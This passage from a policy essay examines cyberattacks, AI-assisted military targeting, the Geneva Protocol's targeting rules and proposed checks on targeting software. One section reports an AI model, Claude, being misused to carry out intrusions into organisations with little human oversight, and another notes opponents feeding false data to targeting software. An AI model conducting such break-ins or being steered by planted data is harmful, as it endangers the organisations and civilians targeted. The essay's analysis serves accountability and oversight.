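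Cyberattacks cause distress. *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks*, in Political Violence at a Glance, describes research that measured the stress hormone cortisol in people exposed to simulated attacks. The researchers found as much bodily stress after cyberattacks as after terror attacks that kill scores of people. In *Cyberattacks, Psychological Distress, and Military Escalation*, Shandler, Gross and Canetti (2023) argue that analysts have overlooked this human side of the threat by focusing mainly on physical destruction.

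But distress did not turn people against their governments. *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust* (2024), another survey experiment, found that cyberattacks did not reduce voters' trust in the government's ability to protect them. In the United States, the attacks increased that trust by making people angrier. The Blitz may have had a similar effect on support for the British government. An attacker who wants voters to pressure their government gains nothing by making them angry with the attacker.

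These experiments cannot rule out that a long campaign would wear people down, because watching a news report is very different from spending a winter without reliable power. They were also conducted in democracies. But they may exaggerate the effect of an attack, because the researchers made sure that every participant saw the news. In Ukraine, only a few local outlets covered the 2015 blackout, none of them on the front page. A Ukrainian government adviser guessed that the 2016 attack, days before Christmas, was mainly meant to cause distress, but it happened while most people were asleep.

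### Who chose the targets of an AI-run campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how intruders misused the company's model Claude to break into other organisations. According to the report, human operators chose the targets, such as companies and government agencies, then built a system that could break into a chosen target with little human involvement. The AI returned to the operators at various points for review and further direction.

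This reverses the division of labour in Gospel and Maven, since people decided whom to attack and software did much of the attacking.

Espionage is a limited guide to disruption because spies have an easier choice of target. They pick an organisation for what its files are likely to contain and can judge their success by reading what they stole, without having to predict how an economy will adapt. A spy who picks the wrong company usually just wastes effort, but a saboteur who makes the same mistake may shut down a hospital. Saboteurs also tend to lose their access the first time they use it, while spies can keep using theirs for years.

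The campaign is relevant to Maschmeyer's argument about speed. Before the 2015 blackout, hackers spent 14 months learning how to operate the equipment they had broken into. Software that can work through an unfamiliar system with little supervision should shorten that period considerably, and might also have caught the mistake that spoiled the 2016 attack. Defenders can use similar software to find and close their own gaps, so the list of reachable systems may shrink as well as grow.

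Operators could also let software choose their targets. It might choose well for espionage, since each theft would show whether the target had been worth attacking. For disruption, it would have very few successes to learn from. Of the five operations in Ukraine, Maschmeyer credits only NotPetya with a measurable effect on the balance of power, and its makers had lost control of it.

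## Legal and policy limits on targeting software

The Hague rules on air warfare never came into force, so in 1942 no treaty clearly prohibited the Air Ministry from naming civilian morale as the aim of its bombing. States agreed on detailed rules only in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which now has more than 170 parties. The United States and Iran signed it without ratifying it, and Israel never signed. Customary law, the rules that states accept as binding without a treaty, still applies to all three and includes most of the Protocol's basic targeting rules.

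### What the Protocol forbids

Four articles matter most for choosing targets:

- Article 48 requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives.
- Article 51(2) forbids attacks on civilians as such, and violence or threats whose primary purpose is to spread terror among them.
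- Article 52(2) defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".
- Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and must call off an attack if it turns out not to be. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

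These rules make Douhet's plan and the British directive of February 1942 unlawful, since both made civilians the object of attack. Article 51 also forbids treating separate military objectives in a town as a single target, which is roughly what area bombing did. Most of the economic school's targets, such as aircraft factories, would still be lawful because they contribute to military action.

An attack that frightens civilians breaks the rule on terror only if fear was its primary purpose, so a court has to determine what the attackers intended. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did this in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. Its appeal judges held in 2006 that attackers can have other aims, provided terror is the principal one, and that judges can infer this from the nature, manner, timing and duration of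 the attacks. Intent would be harder to prove for an attack on a Gaza tower with a real Hamas office inside, because a prosecutor would need evidence that planners chose the tower for the effect on its residents, and a target file that describes only the office contains none.

### Dual-use objects, war-sustaining objects and data

The Protocol has no special category for dual-use objects such as bridges and power stations. If one passes the test in Article 52, the rule of proportionality allows an armed force to attack it unless the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" it anticipates. Lawyers disagree about which harm to count. Some count only the people the explosion would hurt, while others also count the patients who would die if a hospital lost power. They also disagree about whether one military office makes a whole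 tower a military objective.

The military advantage of an attack is as hard to estimate as the harm, because it depends on how well the enemy can substitute. Planners who assume fixed proportions expect output to halve when the enemy loses half of an essential input. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.2 and the input is worth 1 per cent of the total, output falls by only 3.4 per cent. The planners would then overstate the advantage by a factor of about fifteen, and could in good faith accept deaths that the real advantage would not justify. Their mistake might not be a crime, because they are judged by what they could reasonably have known. The problem would be smaller under the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, which excludes advantages that appear only in the long term and so weakens the case for attacking remote parts of an economy.

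The United States reads Article 52 more broadly than most countries. The Pentagon's law of war manual defines military objectives to include objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, such as exports that pay for the fighting. A standard precedent is Union troops' destruction of cotton that the Confederacy sold to buy arms during the American Civil War. In 2015, American aircraft attacked tanker trucks carrying the Islamic State's oil, a main source of the group's income. Critics, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, argue that the link between earning money and fighting is too remote, because almost every business pays taxes that could fund a war.

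A missile factory is a military objective under either reading, but a steel mill that works mainly for export may qualify only under the American one. The White House's figure of 1,450 "industrial base" targets in Iran does not show how many were of each kind. In targeting software, the definition of a target category determines which reading is applied. A program set to find sources of enemy income will return far more entries than one set to find weapons plants, and all of them may be accurate.

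The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), an essay by two law professors, argues that AI is widening what counts as a target through associations in data and estimates of risk. It cites reports of about 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran. That figure doesn't separate the effect of software from that of striking 13,000 targets, but the mechanism is plausible.

Lawyers dispute whether data is an "object" in cyber operations. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to such operations, reports that most of its experts thought it was not, because nobody can see or touch it. Israel and Denmark hold similar views, while France and Norway would protect at least some civilian data. If data is not an object, Article 52 does not protect a country's pension records from deletion as long as the computers that hold them keep working.

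### The gap in American policy

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has never been clearly defined. According to the news site Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, said that it sets requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but does not prohibit any particular weapon. Horowitz also co-wrote the experiments on how people respond to AI advice.

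Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They argue that such software has had little scrutiny because policymakers presume it leaves human judgment intact. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain why the two technologies are treated separately. An autonomous weapon is used only when forces carry out an attack. Targeting software can also shape the objectives, the target list and the later assessment, but it causes harm only if people act on its output. The directive therefore covers a drone that selects one tank by itself but not a program that proposes 1,000 buildings for people to approve, though the program's users must still obey the law of war and their rules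 of engagement.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The memorandum mentions the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" but does not require the directive to cover software that recommends targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the argument that followed over what the new version should contain. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring it under the directive. But a definition wide enough to include Maven might also cover ordinary mapping tools.

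According to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the same memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than an external regulator, accountable for AI. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. This will make it harder for suppliers to set their own limits, as Anthropic tried to do.

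### Congress and the United Nations

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI as part of its annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), people must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The military must also keep records of "target selection data and logic" and a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill forbids using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

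With those records, an investigator could see why a program had proposed a building as a target. The final law's definition of the systems it covers would determine whether such records exist for software that only recommends targets. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, one provision would write the 2023 directive into law, which would protect it from being weakened but could also preserve its gap. The bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office for realistic trials, but the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

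The defense bill was not yet law in the autumn. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a text that the full House had passed with one that only the committee had approved in the Senate. On 12 November, Democrats were still trying to remove a section on weapons technology cooperation with Israel, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026).

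International talks on autonomous weapons have moved more slowly. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiaries. In November 2026 its members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the compromise leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

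Blanchard and Bruun see three ways to deal with targeting software internationally: add it to these talks, start a separate process, or give it no special treatment. Adding it would save diplomats from starting again but tie the issue to talks that have just stalled. Armed forces could adopt all six of the constraints below by their own orders, without waiting for diplomats.

### A written reason for each class of target

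The raids on Schweinfurt failed because planners misjudged how Germany would respond, and in Gaza a file about an office does not include the reason for attacking towers. To address both problems, an officer could sign a short statement before a class of targets goes into the software. It would give the aim, the steps by which attacks should achieve it, a date, and a result that would prove the reasoning wrong. For bearings in 1943, it might have read, "German fighter strength will halve within five months of the end of bearing production, because stocks and half-built aircraft will last about three and a half months." A sceptic could then have asked how anyone knew the size of the stocks.

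One statement would cover each class, so a list of 1,000 targets in 20 classes would need 20 statements. The statements would also help prevent an error that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, in which developers accidentally reward a program for finding low-value targets that are easy to confirm. Nobody can notice this error without knowing what the targets were supposed to achieve.

The best objection to requiring a written statement is that people will write boilerplate, or have a language model write it. A commander who wants to terrorise a city will not say so on a form. Requiring a dated prediction makes empty statements easier to spot but does not prevent them. Secrecy is less of a problem than it seems, because lawyers, inspectors and the staff who must act on the statement can still read it if it is classified. American forces have classified the operational goals of the Iran campaign,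 which keeps the public from judging it but need not stop Congress.

### A limit set by the number of reviewers

An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name has approved it without really reviewing it. Headquarters could set a minimum review time and limit the software to as many targets as the available reviewers can handle. Ten posts staffed around the clock could review 720 targets a day at 20 minutes each, and any others would wait until the commander found more reviewers.

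Rosen and Anderson-Samways want people to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. Without a limit, however, a staff with too few reviewers will shorten each review.

Commanders would object that delay gets people killed, and they would be right about a missile launcher preparing to fire. Such targets need an exemption, though a careless staff could apply it too broadly. Delay matters much less for buildings that planners list before a war. Fifty reviewers could spend two hours on each of 1,000 such targets in one 40-hour week. The limit would restrict commanders most in a long war against a strong enemy, when they would have the best reasons to ask for an exception. It also guarantees only that reviewers have time, and the experiments on AI advice do not establish that people use extra time well.

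### Expiry dates and separate sources

The target record behind the Minab strike was about ten years out of date. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blamed both the people who failed to update a database and those who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". Expiry dates would address the problem of outdated records. Each record would show when someone last confirmed how people used the site, and after a set period the software would stop proposing the site as a target until someone checked it again.

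Suppose that 1 per cent of listed sites change to civilian use each year. After ten years without checks, about 96 entries in every 1,000 would be wrong. If a yearly check caught every change, no more than about 10 would be wrong at any time. Yearly checks are practical because, at an hour per entry, about 50 people could re-examine 78,000 records a year, the number in the American catalogue in 1959. A runway could go longer between checks than a building that shares a block with houses.

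Reviewers could easily evade the requirement by renewing a target's date without checking the target, so confirmation should require new evidence, preferably from outside the military's own databases. Those databases all had the wrong address for the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Each target file would have to show where every piece of evidence came from, and at least one piece would need a separate origin, such as a recent image or a local directory. Software could trace these origins and warn a reviewer when two apparently independent reports rest on the same intercepted call.

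An enemy could exploit a requirement for separate sources, which is a more serious drawback than its cost. It could, for example, create a web page that falsely identifies a barracks as a school. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly warn that opponents will feed false sensor data to targeting software. A conflict between sources should therefore lead to a closer look instead of automatic removal of the target. The law already supports this approach. The Protocol presumes that a school is civilian if its use is in doubt, but a closer look may resolve the doubt a fake web page creates. For some targets, especially people in hiding, only one secret source may exist. A force that refused to attack without a second would give up some lawful targets, so a better rule might send those cases to a more senior officer.

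### People who argue against the list

The British experts who reviewed the ball-bearing plan shared its central mistake, but the rivals of 1944 had a reason to look for errors in each other's figures. A headquarters could create a similar rivalry by giving a small permanent staff the same data as its targeting software and direct access to the commander. Before the commander approved a class of targets, this staff would argue for a different target system or for no attack. It would need more freedom than the Jockey Committee, which could change the priority of aircraft factories as targets but not question whether to attack them.

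Objections from people whose job is to object can become a ritual that everyone ignores. Zuckerman and the Unit fought hard because each was defending a plan, and an appointed critic may not care as much. Giving critics their own plan to defend would help, but it would also lead to more quarrels and withheld papers.

Arguing about target systems also takes time. In 1944, Eisenhower chose the railways 26 days after the Unit's oil draft, a gap about two thirds as long as the 38-day air campaign against Iran. Most of this arguing therefore has to happen before a war, when staffs are drawing up the plans anyway.

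### Damage assessment by people who did not choose the targets

Zuckerman helped to judge the railway plan he had designed, and Central Command reportedly held on to the first report into its own strike on Minab. Assessors should report to someone outside the command that chose the targets. They would measure results against the written reason for each class of target, and could supply the independently checked examples that developers need. The Senate bill's repository of failures and near misses would give them material, if the units involved reported honestly.

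Outsiders may misunderstand the purpose of an attack, and they can rarely visit a site in enemy territory. Some of the best evidence may come from intercepted messages that an intelligence service refuses to share. Operational staffs will also need to know quickly whether a launcher survived, and they should keep making that assessment themselves. The independent team could take the slower questions, such as whether a factory's customers found another supplier. Independence would be of little use to the team without funding, as the planned cut to the Pentagon's testing office shows.

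### New rules or better enforcement

Several of these constraints only spell out what Article 57 already requires. Planners must do everything feasible to verify a target, so they should not rely on a ten-year-old record when a search would turn up newer evidence. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime under existing law. The Lieber Institute essay adds that using AI does not relieve commanders of responsibility. It also argues that armed forces fail to follow the rules in order, moving straight to proportionality and accepting some civilian deaths when they should first take the slower steps that might avoid them. On this view, governments should enforce existing duties.

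The word "feasible" is the weak point, because many states take it to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A commander who has decided to strike 1,000 targets in a day can say that a longer review was not feasible that day. A launcher about to fire forces a quick decision, but the commander chooses how quickly to strike a building that has stood for ten years. A fixed limit on records or on reviews per officer would make that choice visible, and an inspector could check it without second-guessing decisions made in battle. These limits belong in military orders, which staffs can change as they learn, and don't require a treaty.

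Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also require a legal review of targeting software as a "means or method of warfare", like the one Article 36 of the Protocol prescribes for new weapons. The review could examine categories and cut-off scores before anyone used them. Dorsey and Bo trace the duty of precautions through the whole targeting cycle, which supports applying the law while planners are still making the list.

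Existing law gives less support for the written reason, the standing critics and the independent assessors. Article 52 requires each attack to offer a definite military advantage, but the Schweinfurt plants would easily have passed that test in 1943. The law restrains harm to civilians but does not stop an air force from wasting effort on targets that make no difference. The three constraints are mainly good strategy, though they would also prevent civilian deaths in attacks that achieve nothing.

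An opponent's refusal to accept limits is a weaker reason to reject most of these limits than it appears. Under the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians. A force also gains nothing by hitting a school or a useless factory, whatever the enemy does. The enemy's conduct matters most for the limit on numbers, because an enemy that reviews no targets may strike first. That risk is a reason to train more reviewers before a war.

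### What would change in cyber operations

The limit on numbers, the expiry date and the separate check would each need a different form for cyber operations. Counting approved targets would have missed nearly all the harm from NotPetya, which spread far beyond the accounting program where it started. A useful limit would restrict how far the code can spread and which systems it can run on. Reviewers would need time to test whether the code stays within those limits, since even NotPetya's makers apparently misjudged how far it would spread.

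Records of a network can go out of date overnight, when the owner installs an update or moves a service to another machine. A one-year expiry date would therefore be useless, and operators would have to check the records again shortly before acting. Every check risks discovery, as does a second intrusion to confirm the first one's findings. The separate source should therefore come from outside the network where possible, such as contracts or public tenders that show who depends on the system.

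The form of the written reason could stay the same, but operators should sign it before they start looking for a way into a system, so that the access they find does not determine their aim. The intelligence service would readily support the standing critics, because it loses a source whenever saboteurs reveal that they are inside. Independent assessors could do much the same job, although the attackers may no longer be able to observe a system once they disable it. The assessors would then have to rely on reports from the victim and from the security firms that investigate the damage, as researchers did in Ukraine.
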